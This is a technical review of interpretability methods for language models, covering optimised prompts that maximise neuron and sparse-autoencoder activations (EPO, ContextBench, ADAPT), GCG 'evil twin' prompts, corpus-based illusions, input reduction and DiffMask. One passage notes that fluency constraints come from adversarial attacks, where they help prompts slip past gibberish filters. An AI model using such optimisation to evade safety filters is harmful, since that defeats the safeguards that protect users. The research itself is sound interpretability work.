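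The best λ depends on the feature, and nobody knows it in advance. For one neuron in layer 12, EPO found "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 4.61 and a cross-entropy of 4.05. It also found "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 6.78 and a cross-entropy of 9.59. The second prompt has the higher penalised score only when λ is below about 0.39. This threshold would be different for a neuron with activations on another scale.

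EPO therefore uses eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the previous one. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts, each made of 12 random tokens.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on each prompt, and use the gradient to find the 512 most promising replacement tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, replace the token at one random position with a random choice from that position's 512 candidates.
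4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their exact activations and cross-entropies.
5. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ. One copy can win for several values.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in total.

The random choice in step 3 makes sense because a candidate's exact rank is not very informative. Performance was substantially worse when the eight winners in step 5 had to be different prompts. EPO outputs a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt found by the search beats on both activation and fluency. A researcher can then choose among prompts ranging from readable text with moderate activations to gibberish with high ones.

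Thompson and colleagues found that the search often got stuck at a local maximum, where none of the swaps it tried improved the score. EPO therefore restarts from a single prompt every 30 rounds. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that value and discards the other seven. The frontier is much worse right after a restart, but within ten rounds it is typically better along its whole length than it was before.

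### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues first searched for prompts that make Pythia predict a particular word, a target whose results are easy to judge. They scored each prompt by how much the word's logit exceeded that of the most likely alternative. They had to exclude prompts containing the word itself, because the search often just repeated it. For "grand", one result was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", which leads naturally to "grand opening". The prompt's cross-entropy is 4.75, about one standard deviation above the average for the Pile.

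They then ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10, starting each run from different random tokens. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases that introduce an example. The table shows only the endings of some of the prompts, but its figures are for the full prompts.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
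| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple". These misspellings suggest that it responds to the idea of giving an example as well as to the exact word, and someone looking only at the most activating excerpts from a corpus could easily miss them. Thompson and colleagues also argue that prompts such as "example f.ie." exploit a circuit that responds to several cues at once. The activations only weakly support this. The ordinary phrase "so for example" reached 7.34, almost the same as the 7.43 for "example f.ie.", and the prompt with the highest activation contained "example" only once. The prompts also differ in their other words, so a proper test would change the phrase and keep the rest of the text fixed.

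Many unrelated prompts activate the neuron at levels below 5, so "example" describes only its strongest responses. Another neuron, in layer 3, had no clear pattern even at its highest activations. It responded to words such as "nodal", "modules" and "depending", and to list markers such as "1:". EPO's prompts activated this neuron more strongly than any text the researchers found in the Pile, but the researchers still could not tell what the neuron did.

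A single EPO run can also be unreliable. Across the 60 runs, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 varied from 0 to 8.6. The connection to examples appears only at activations above 5, so a researcher whose only run reached 2.4 would have been unlikely to find it. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO only once on each of six other neurons, so those results could be just as incomplete.

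The starting text explains only part of this variation, because random choices during the search can also lead to very different results. *ADAPT* reports repeated searches from identical prompts, using a simpler search with neither the fluency penalty nor the shared population. On 50 latents, most of them difficult, the median gap between the best and worst repetition was 20% of the highest activation in a reference dataset. Text written by a language model was a better starting point than random tokens in 62% of cases.

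### Comparison with real text

The usual alternative to optimisation is to run the model on a large corpus and collect the excerpts that activate a feature most. For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 most activating excerpts from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, well within the range of ordinary text, EPO's activations were 1 to 1.5 higher. The comparison uses the results of 60 EPO runs, so a single run would often have done worse.

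A broader experiment on the residual stream, the vector that carries information from one layer to the next, was less favourable to EPO. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for text that aligned the residual stream with each direction as closely as possible. They compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile and with 1,024 prompts of random tokens. They expressed each result as a number of standard deviations above the average for random prompts, because some directions are easier to reach than others.

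Without a limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest alignments. Compared with only the EPO prompts that had a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile excerpts had slightly higher alignments, though the results were broadly similar. The paper's general claim that optimisation consistently produces higher activations than real text therefore holds here only if unnatural prompts are allowed. Scanning more text could only have raised the figures for the Pile. However, the model may not use a random direction, so the result might not carry over to neurons or sparse-autoencoder latents.

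Computing time also affects the choice between the two methods. An EPO search runs the model on 256 candidates in each of 300 rounds, or 76,800 in total. This took about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card. At that speed, 60 runs on a single neuron take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and one run on each of a thousand neurons takes more than two days. A corpus scan also takes a lot of computation, but a single scan can record the best excerpts for thousands of features. EPO is therefore most practical for studying a few features closely.

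### Words made of two tokens

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck, and more computing time does not necessarily help. Suppose a vocabulary splits "canoe" into "can" and "oe", and "kayak" into "kay" and "ak". The prompt contains "canoe" and has a penalised score of 3, and the same prompt with "kayak" would score 5. Changing only the first token produces "kayoe", and changing only the second produces "canak". Neither is a word, so the cross-entropy rises sharply, and the neuron may not respond to either. If both changed prompts score 1, the search rejects them and never reaches "kayak".

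Better estimates would not solve this, because each single swap actually lowers the score. The score improves only when both tokens change together, and checking pairs takes a lot of compute. With 512 candidates for each position, two positions have 262,144 combinations, about a thousand times the number of prompts EPO runs in a round.

The fluency penalty makes the trap harder to escape because it heavily penalises half-finished words. EPO partly addresses this by using a range of penalties. If "kayoe" activates the neuron more than "canoe" does, it may be selected for the smallest λ and survive to the next round. Another swap can then complete the word, and because the prompts for all eight values of λ are selected from the same 256, "kayak" can be selected for the larger values too. This doesn't work if the half-finished word doesn't increase the activation.

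Thompson and colleagues suggested letting EPO insert and delete tokens, so that it could change a prompt's length as well as its words. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tried larger changes to the prompt. In one version of its method, a language model periodically rewrites the prompts EPO has found. In another, the tokens that contribute most to the activation stay fixed while a second model fills in most of the others, so several tokens can change in one step.

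## How strong and how readable optimised prompts are

Neurons are awkward targets for feature visualisation because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse-autoencoder latents are meant to respond to one thing each, which makes it easier to judge whether an optimised prompt contains the right pattern. For many published latents, the prompt can also be compared with material on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows the corpus excerpts that activate each latent most and an automatically generated description.

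In 2024, researchers applied Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to such latents in GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most of the prompts resembled the corpus excerpts for the same latents. On GPT-2, some activated a latent more strongly than any excerpt, but the corpus had only about three million tokens, so its excerpts were easy to beat. A more useful result came from a Gemma latent that the researchers had assumed detected prohibited things. Its prompts were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first reading was probably wrong. *ADAPT* describes the prompts from this work as moderately interpretable.

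### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to compare methods on a larger set of tasks. Its latest version includes 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 500 story tasks. The researchers picked the latents by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether activation falls on one token or spreads over a passage. The detailed results cover only the 102 latents from Gemma.

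A method's score on a latent is the highest activation among its prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes text that repeats the same word. The upper limit is generous, since Thompson and colleagues used 6 as the edge of ordinary text for Pythia. Their prompt ending in "example f.ie." has a cross-entropy of 8.02 and would be allowed here. Cross-entropies from different models aren't strictly comparable, but a prompt can clearly fall within these limits without being readable.

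Graham and colleagues also tested their two extensions of EPO, which can change several tokens at once. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives the chatbot model GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o writes new prompts, including grammatical paraphrases of the best ones, and EPO-Assist adds them to the search. GPT-4o receives neither the latent's description nor any corpus excerpts, so its only information about the latent comes from EPO's prompts.

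In EPO-Inpainting, the second model is LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, then freezes each remaining token with 25% probability. In the 36-token prompts used for the latents, this leaves about 20 tokens for LLaDA to replace.

The comparison also included Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search that EPO extends. GCG has no fluency penalty. For a method without access to the model's internals, Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the corpus excerpts and Neuronpedia's description and asked it to write a strongly activating text. The table shows how often each method reached a higher activation than EPO, GPT-4o or the excerpts.

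| Method | Beats EPO | Beats GPT-4o | Beats corpus excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 6.3% | 82.1% | 68.8% |

The advantage over corpus excerpts is large. The gain from the two extensions is much less certain, because against EPO the 95% confidence interval is 47.4% to 66.3% for EPO-Assist and 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting. GCG does badly mainly because most of its prompts exceed the fluency limit.

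Graham and colleagues also report average activations, with each activation divided by the highest among that latent's corpus excerpts. Within the fluency limits, EPO averaged 3.11 and EPO-Inpainting 3.79. These figures are hard to trust because one corpus excerpt scored 35.38, when none should score above 1. The divisor was apparently too small for some latents. This doesn't affect the win rates, since the methods use the same divisor for each latent.

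The ranking of methods also depends on whether the target is the highest activation on any token or the mean activation across the prompt. When the researchers optimised and measured the mean, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents and beat EPO-Inpainting on 59.8%, even within the fluency limits.

The individual cases are a better argument for using optimisation to find explanations. For one latent, the corpus excerpts suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO's methods got stronger activations with famous people from the past. For another, the description misled GPT-4o, while the optimised prompts showed that the latent responded mostly to the number "1". In both cases, the prompts suggested a specific correction that a researcher could test on new text.

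In the story tasks, a method edits one sentence of a short story to make a target word more likely than the natural continuation, and the edit must make sense in context. In a story about a hike, EPO changed "He checked the weather forecast and packed extra water" to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". The new sentence favours "injured" over "triumphant" when the hiker reaches the summit. The 500 tasks appear to be 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, and the main evaluation used only the first of the five.

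EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8% of stories, but GPT-4o alone beat EPO-Assist on 83.3%. GPT-4o had an advantage when used alone because it was given the target word, which it wasn't inside EPO-Assist. Edits can also score well by taking shortcuts. Graham and colleagues found that eight of the 20 EPO edits they inspected simply inserted the target word, compared with two of 20 for EPO-Assist. In a story about a healthcare plan that might be "rash", EPO added "shingles", which made "rash" more likely through its medical meaning.

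Graham and colleagues checked cross-entropy as a measure of fluency by asking five people to rate 80 edited sentences from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between the average rating and fluency as measured by cross-entropy was 0.94. This supports using cross-entropy to measure how natural a sentence sounds, although the sample mixed polished sentences from GPT-4o with rougher ones from EPO, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The raters did not judge whether a more natural prompt explains a latent better.

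### ADAPT

*ADAPT* introduces a method of the same name to cope with noisy swap estimates and inconsistent searches. It explores several regions of text at once and doesn't rely on the gradient alone:

1. Build the starting prompts by beam search, which extends the best texts found so far with likely next tokens and keeps the best results. Run three of these searches separately.
2. In each of 25 further rounds, choose at random between two kinds of swap. One draws new tokens from the 512 with the best gradient estimates, and the other from the model's own next-token predictions.
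3. Run the model on the changed prompts and measure the latent's activation at the last token, minus a fluency penalty.
4. Reserve two places for the best prompts from each of the three searches. Give the remaining places to prompts that improve most on the previous best of their own search, up to a limit for each search.

The beam search also inserts tokens in the middle of a prompt. If a latent responded only to "foo", a search that could only add tokens at the end would tend to produce "foo foo foo", even if changing the words before a single "foo" would raise the activation further. Keeping the three searches separate stops minor variations of one prompt from taking every place.

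The fluency penalty starts low, so that it hardly restricts the early search. Its weight in round t is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

λ_max is the largest weight (3 in the tests), s controls how suddenly the weight rises, and t_mid is the round in which it reaches half its maximum. Researchers can also set a threshold so that the penalty applies only to cross-entropy above it.

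The main test used 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers, and compared raw activations without regard to fluency. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, than pure beam search on 84.0% and than EPO on 78.6%. GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different latents, which helps explain why combining them worked.

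The result for EPO is weak evidence of how the method performs at full strength. EPO optimises partly for fluency, which this test does not measure, as the researchers acknowledge. It also ran with much less computation than in Thompson and colleagues' experiments. With six prompts, 50 rounds and up to 32 candidates per prompt in each round, it could try at most 9,600 candidates, an eighth as many as in those experiments.

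The experiment shows that the starting prompt matters, but not that generated text is generally a better start than random tokens. The researchers compared only one prompt of each kind, chosen because they had given the highest and lowest average activations among six starting prompts.

ADAPT can also look for text that activates two latents together. Simply adding their activations, a and b, could favour a prompt that activates one strongly and the other not at all. The researchers instead maximised

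$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, whereas 10 and 0 give only 10. For a latent about the Marvel films and another about magnets, one result was "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The adjacent words "Stark" and "magnet" cover both topics, since Tony Stark is a Marvel character. A corpus search would find such a combination only if someone had written it. Some pairs of latents cannot be activated together, for instance when each needs a different word in the same position.

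### The dispute over fluency

Thompson and colleagues treat fluency as necessary because ordinary language occupies a tiny part of the space of possible prompts, and nothing keeps a search for activation alone within that part. Graham and colleagues add that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use and to reveal patterns that carry over to other text, but they assume this without testing it.

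According to *ADAPT*, researchers borrowed the fluency requirement from adversarial attacks, where it helps prompts get past filters that detect gibberish. An attacker also has many ways to produce a forbidden answer, so a successful prompt may reveal little about any particular mechanism, whereas feature visualisation already targets a specific latent. A fluency penalty could still help by steering the search away from poor local maxima or by making the results easier to interpret, and the researchers tested both possibilities.

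When GCG was run on 50 latents, most of them difficult, with fluency penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, higher penalties gave lower activations across the whole set. This is good evidence that a constant penalty does not help the search, but it is not evidence against ADAPT's penalty, which takes effect mainly in later rounds.

For the second, three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for those 50 latents and ten more on which optimisation had already beaten the corpus. For each latent, they saw an explanation written by the authors, the top corpus excerpts, and one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT, without knowing which method had produced which prompt. They scored each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the excerpts). Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect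 agreement).

The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. For GCG, activation and rating had a correlation of 0.645, and prompts that beat the corpus were overwhelmingly interpretable. Adding ten latents with high activations probably strengthened this correlation. The significance of ADAPT's advantage is overstated. The test statistic is too large for 60 pairs of scores, so the researchers apparently counted each rater's score as a separate observation, although three scores for the same prompt are not independent.

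A penalty of 1 may have been too weak to change the prompts much. For example, if one prompt has an activation of 80 and a cross-entropy of 10, and a more readable one has 70 and 4, their scores with a penalty of 1 are 70 and 66, so the search keeps the less readable prompt. If the activations were a tenth as large, the scores would be −2 and 3, and the search would keep the more readable one. Most of the test latents were from the last three layers, where activations tend to be much larger.

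The rating scale also limits what the experiment can show. A clear pattern that differed from the corpus excerpts could score only 4, so the excerpts were in effect the correct answer. But optimisation is most useful when the excerpts are misleading, as with the latent for the number "1", and in such cases a faithful prompt might have lost points. The raters also saw an explanation, so they could check whether a prompt fitted it without having to work out the latent's role from the prompt alone.

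The two sides partly want different things from a prompt. *ADAPT* gives reasonable evidence that, for labelling a latent, finding a high activation matters more than applying a modest fluency penalty. It leaves open whether a stronger penalty, adjusted to each latent's scale, would help. For finding text that might trigger a feature in real use, fluency is part of the goal, and some loss of activation may be worth accepting.

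### What unreadable prompts contain

An unreadable prompt can still be informative if a researcher can tell which tokens matter. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied ten-token prompts that GCG had optimised to make a model produce a particular continuation. The main experiment used 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each of which produced exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. One was "tables Its 590 chapel wide Rosadian", after which the model wrote "marble floor is the largest in the world".

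The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, and the average shortened prompt lost 2.6 of its ten tokens. Digits, punctuation and code fragments made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the remaining ones. The search has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some tokens are probably only filler.

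Deleting the last token almost never worked. Pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts were mostly absent from Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the last token and the first word of the continuation was about as common as pairs in ordinary writing. The prompts therefore usually ended naturally.

Next, the researchers replaced each remaining token in turn with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. At least one replacement left the continuation unchanged for 76.4% of the tokens. Some tokens had hundreds of such replacements with unrelated meanings. For example, "tables" could become "app". Others were closer to keywords and had a few replacements of similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Changing a keyword could also change the output in a sensible way. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest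 city in Canada.

However, the prompts were more than lists of keywords, because the order of their tokens mattered. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, the new continuations matched the originals with an average score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling can split words made of several tokens, which may account for part of the mismatch.

The four authors also marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of two harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the others. People can therefore recognise some of the structure, but the authors could see the continuation while choosing. A researcher interpreting an unknown latent has no such answer to compare with the prompt.

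Ordinary text responded similarly to deletions. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. They concluded that the strange prompts exploit the way models process language in general. *Unnatural language processing* (2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reported that models process machine-made prompts along a distinct pathway. Both could be true, because two prompts can respond similarly to deletions while producing different activations inside the model.

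These prompts targeted a continuation instead of a latent, so the exact proportions may not carry over to feature visualisation. But optimised prompts for latents usually have a fixed length too, and padding could easily mislead a researcher who reads meaning into every token. Thompson and colleagues ran a related check on neurons, trying 32 other tokens at each position and recording the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop is large, the neuron needs that precise token. A neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while one in layer 17 depended on earlier ones.

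### Strong activations and ordinary behaviour

A prompt can be strong and readable and still be a poor guide to what a feature usually does. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found an early sign of this problem using corpus searches. They searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets or bags.

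Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of the ten sentences that activated each of 25 neurons most strongly. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. Each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns in 82% of cases, about the same as for neurons. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron or direction to represent a concept.

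Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the text collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together in that space, so the sentences from one collection that activate a neuron most often have something in common, even if the neuron does not represent it. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see patterns.

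Researchers use this result to argue for optimisation, because a search over all possible text does not depend on one collection. *ADAPT* adds that optimisation can separate features that tend to occur together in a corpus, such as a topic and the language of the text. It also claims that optimised prompts have a causal basis that corpus examples lack, since the search constructs inputs that cause the activation, but a corpus excerpt causes the activation too. With either kind of text, a researcher has to change individual words to find out which ones are responsible. The advantage of optimisation is instead that it can try combinations that nobody has written.

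Optimisation doesn't remove the problem that a feature's highest activations may not be typical of how it works, because it seeks even more extreme activations. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts can mislead in such cases. Their "example" neuron may be one, if most of its ordinary activity consists of weaker responses to unrelated text.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers one reply to the objection. The researchers studied neurons that promote a particular next token, expecting them to behave more consistently across contexts than neurons in general. They also searched the Pile, which combines many kinds of text, and the top prompts for each case they examined came from at least two of its parts. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activates most strongly only in a narrow context, and they did not study weaker activations.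 Two sources are also a modest safeguard, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found different patterns across four sources.

Thompson and colleagues suggest looking at examples from several levels of activation and searching for more varied prompts. EPO already returns prompts with a range of activations, but these are only the strongest it could find at each level of fluency, not a sample of the feature's ordinary behaviour. Such a sample has to come from real text, where excerpts at moderate activations can show what the feature usually responds to. Optimised prompts can then test whether the apparent pattern holds in combinations that the corpus lacks.

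## Learning which words can be masked

Feature visualisation produces new text, but researchers often already have a text and want to know which of its words a prediction depends on. To answer the equivalent question for images, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask that replaces parts of a photograph with blur. Applying this method to text requires choosing what replaces a masked word. The simplest option is to delete the word and see whether the prediction changes.

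### What remains after deletion

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with input reduction, which removes the least important word again and again for as long as the prediction stays the same. They defined the importance of word i as the fall in the probability of the original label y when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

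Calculating this exactly takes one run of the model per word, so they estimated it by multiplying each word's embedding by the gradient. This is HotFlip's estimate with the zero vector in place of a new token. They report that the estimate chose the same words for removal as the exact calculation. They also used beam search, following up to five sequences of deletions at once, to find the shortest possible remnants.

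The experiments tested models that predate BERT on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. In SNLI, it predicts whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact.

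The remnants averaged 2.3 words in SQuAD, 1.5 in SNLI and 2.3 in VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One question about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The researchers then gave crowd workers the same tasks, using 200 examples per task that the models had classified correctly. The last column of the table shows a second round, after a change to the models' training. SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are the percentage of correct answers.

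| Task | People, full text | People, remnant | People, remnant after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, hypothesis follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When workers chose between a remnant and a random selection of the same number of words, they preferred the remnant between 42% and 62% of the time, which is close to chance. The models were right on every remnant only because the procedure never allowed their predictions to change. Some of that agreement comes from selection, because SNLI has only three labels and a seven-word hypothesis offers seven chances to find a single word that gives the original label.

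In one example, a paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word deleted was "Broncos", which already made it impossible to tell which team the question meant. The model's confidence stayed near 0.9 as further deletions reduced the question to "Where did practice Super?" and dropped only when "Where" was deleted too.

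Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, because training had never taught the models to be unsure about fragments. They therefore trained the models further to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when given a remnant. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, and the average remnant grew to 5.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in SNLI and 2.9 in VQA. In one example, the remnant "did" became "spend Astor money on?". People did better on most of the new remnants, though still far worse than on full questions. Training on randomly shortened inputs brought no such improvement.

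Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020) reports that models trained on other kinds of text did nearly as well on the remnants as on full inputs, and argues that overconfidence does not explain this result well. Similarly, Feng and colleagues had found that a second SNLI model gave the same prediction on 81.3% of the remnants made for the first. The remnants may therefore contain cues that many models use but people do not.

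Reduction also doesn't always produce nonsense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied it to BERT models that classify sentiment, and most of the reduced inputs it discusses made sense. A single word such as "terrible" can settle a sentiment label, whereas a question needs several words to be clear. But Feng and colleagues say their sentiment models behaved much like their other models, so the task alone cannot explain the difference.

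Deleting words removes information, but it also produces a different text, often one unlike anything in the training data. The model's response to that text may not reflect how it used the original words.

### How a half-masked word leaks

A mask can instead keep every position and replace the embedding of a masked word with a baseline vector b. To adjust the mask by gradient descent, a researcher lets each value m lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as Fong and Vedaldi did with pixels:

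$$e' = m\,e + (1 - m)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e' - b = m\,(e - b)$$

As the second equation shows, when m is above zero, it affects only the length of the difference between the masked embedding and the baseline, not its direction. Dimming a pixel also preserves its colour, but a language model can undo the dimming of a word because its layers typically rescale their inputs to a standard size.

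Take e = (3, 4), a baseline of zero, and a layer that divides its input by the input's length. To avoid dividing by zero, such layers add a small constant, here 0.00001, to the squared length.

| Mask value m | Masked embedding | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (0.600, 0.800) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | (0.600, 0.800) |
| 0.01 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.599, 0.798) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When a word's mask value m is 0.01, the layer still receives practically the whole word, but a penalty on the sum of the mask values counts it as 99% deleted. Gradient descent can therefore shrink every mask value to 0.01, which almost eliminates the penalty while preserving the prediction. Since every word then has the same value, the mask can't be used to identify which words mattered.

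Real models leak less than this example. BERT adds a vector for the word's position before the first rescaling. If that vector is (1, 0), the layer receives (4, 4) at m = 1 and (1.03, 0.04) at m = 0.01, which it rescales to about (0.71, 0.71) and (1.00, 0.04). The word has nearly vanished, though a later layer could still amplify the remaining 0.04. Llama does not add position vectors to its embeddings, so it lacks this protection. However, each of its layers reads a rescaled copy of its input and adds the result to the unscaled original. The word therefore reaches the first layer's calculations at almost full strength, but its direct contribution to later layers remains small.

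Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, used soft masks of this kind on a model that classifies DNA sequences, with six letters of DNA per token. They trained a second network to give each token a mask value, and multiplied the token's embedding by that value. This leaves the embedding's direction unchanged, which they regard as an advantage because the token keeps its meaning while its influence shrinks. The classifier had to identify which of four broad groups of organisms a sequence came from. Its accuracy was 98.4% with the soft masks, compared with 99.1% on unmasked sequences, and fell to 76.4% when they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1.

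Leakage would produce this drop, but there is another possible cause: rounding completely removes a token that the mask had kept at 0.4, and the classifier may have legitimately needed that token. One result also counts against strong leakage. When Berman and colleagues inverted the soft masks, so that a value of 0.98 became 0.02, accuracy was only 46.7%. If a token at 0.02 were as useful as a whole one, accuracy should have stayed high. Their method also applied the mask a second time to the model's final vectors, after all the rescaling, which may have limited the leakage. They did not test the method on ordinary language.

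### DiffMask

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, based their method, DiffMask, on the principle that only a value of exactly zero is sure to hide a word. They also wanted to avoid what they call hindsight bias, which is assuming that a model ignored a word because removing it doesn't change the output. For example, a model might decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Reduction can cut the sequence to a single 8 without changing the answer, but the model must have counted all the 8s and 1s to answer correctly in general.

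DiffMask works in five steps:

1. Run the trained model on a text and save its output y and the hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth, let a small network read a token's embedding and hidden state and produce a number γ, which is high if the token should stay.
3. Use γ to draw a random gate between 0 and 1 at each layer, and multiply a token's gates together to get its mask value z. A single zero at any layer removes the token.
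4. Replace each embedding e with z e + (1 − z) b, where b is a learned baseline vector that all texts share, and run the model again to get a new output ŷ.
5. Adjust the small networks and b so that fewer tokens stay while ŷ remains close to y. The model under study never changes.

The random gates in step 3 make it possible to train with exact zeros. With the settings De Cao and colleagues used for BERT's input tokens, a gate v is

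$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{0.2}\right), \qquad v = \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.2)$$

Here u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into that range. (The paper prints the formula with the two ends of the stretched range swapped.) The stretching and cutting turn every s below one sixth into an exact zero. For γ = 0, the gate is zero in 42% of draws, above 0.9 in 38% and in between in the other 20%. Values between 0 and 1 can still leak information, but the frequent zeros force the small network to learn what happens when a word is truly absent.

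The random draw also gives the penalty a usable gradient. Counting the tokens that stay is no help to gradient descent, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. The probability that a gate is not zero changes smoothly with γ:

$$P(v \neq 0) = \sigma(\gamma + 0.2 \ln 5) \approx \sigma(\gamma + 0.32)$$

DiffMask minimises the expected number of tokens that stay, which is the sum of such probabilities over the text, as long as the change in output stays within a limit δ:

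$$\min \sum_i P(z_i \neq 0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y \,\Vert\, \hat{y}) \leq \delta$$

This penalty is the same for a gate of 0.01 as for a gate of 1, so lowering a gate reduces the penalty only if the gate reaches zero. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two outputs are identical. In the sentiment experiment, δ was 0.5, which lets the probability of the original label fall to about 0.61 if the model was certain of it. In practice, the method adds λ(D − δ) to the expected count and raises λ while D exceeds δ, so individual texts can still exceed the limit. After training, a token's attribution is the probability that it stays.

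The small networks protect against hindsight bias. Because they are trained on a whole dataset, they must learn a rule that works across many texts rather than a trick that works on one. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted the masks and baseline to a single example, the search masked every hidden state at every layer, because it could learn a baseline that produced the right output by itself. With neither the small networks nor a learned baseline, the method found no meaningful pattern.

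This protection is weaker at the upper layers, where the model has largely computed its answer and a network that takes those layers as input can keep just the words that support that answer. De Cao and colleagues make a similar objection to a rival method whose mask depends on later layers. The early layers are therefore better evidence of what the model could not yet discard.

### What DiffMask found

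De Cao and colleagues mainly checked the method on a small model that received two digits, such as 8 and 1, and decided whether the first occurred more often than the second in a sequence of up to ten digits. The model was over 99% accurate. Its first layer separated the two relevant digits from the others, and the second layer could then count them. The researchers therefore took the correct attribution to be an equal share for each hidden state that belonged to a relevant digit.

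They measured the distance from this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. DiffMask scored 0.00, while exhaustive erasure and integrated gradients both scored 0.27. Two methods that add noise to the input scored 0.18 and 0.24. DiffMask kept every digit at the embedding layer, where the model had not yet compared the sequence with the query.

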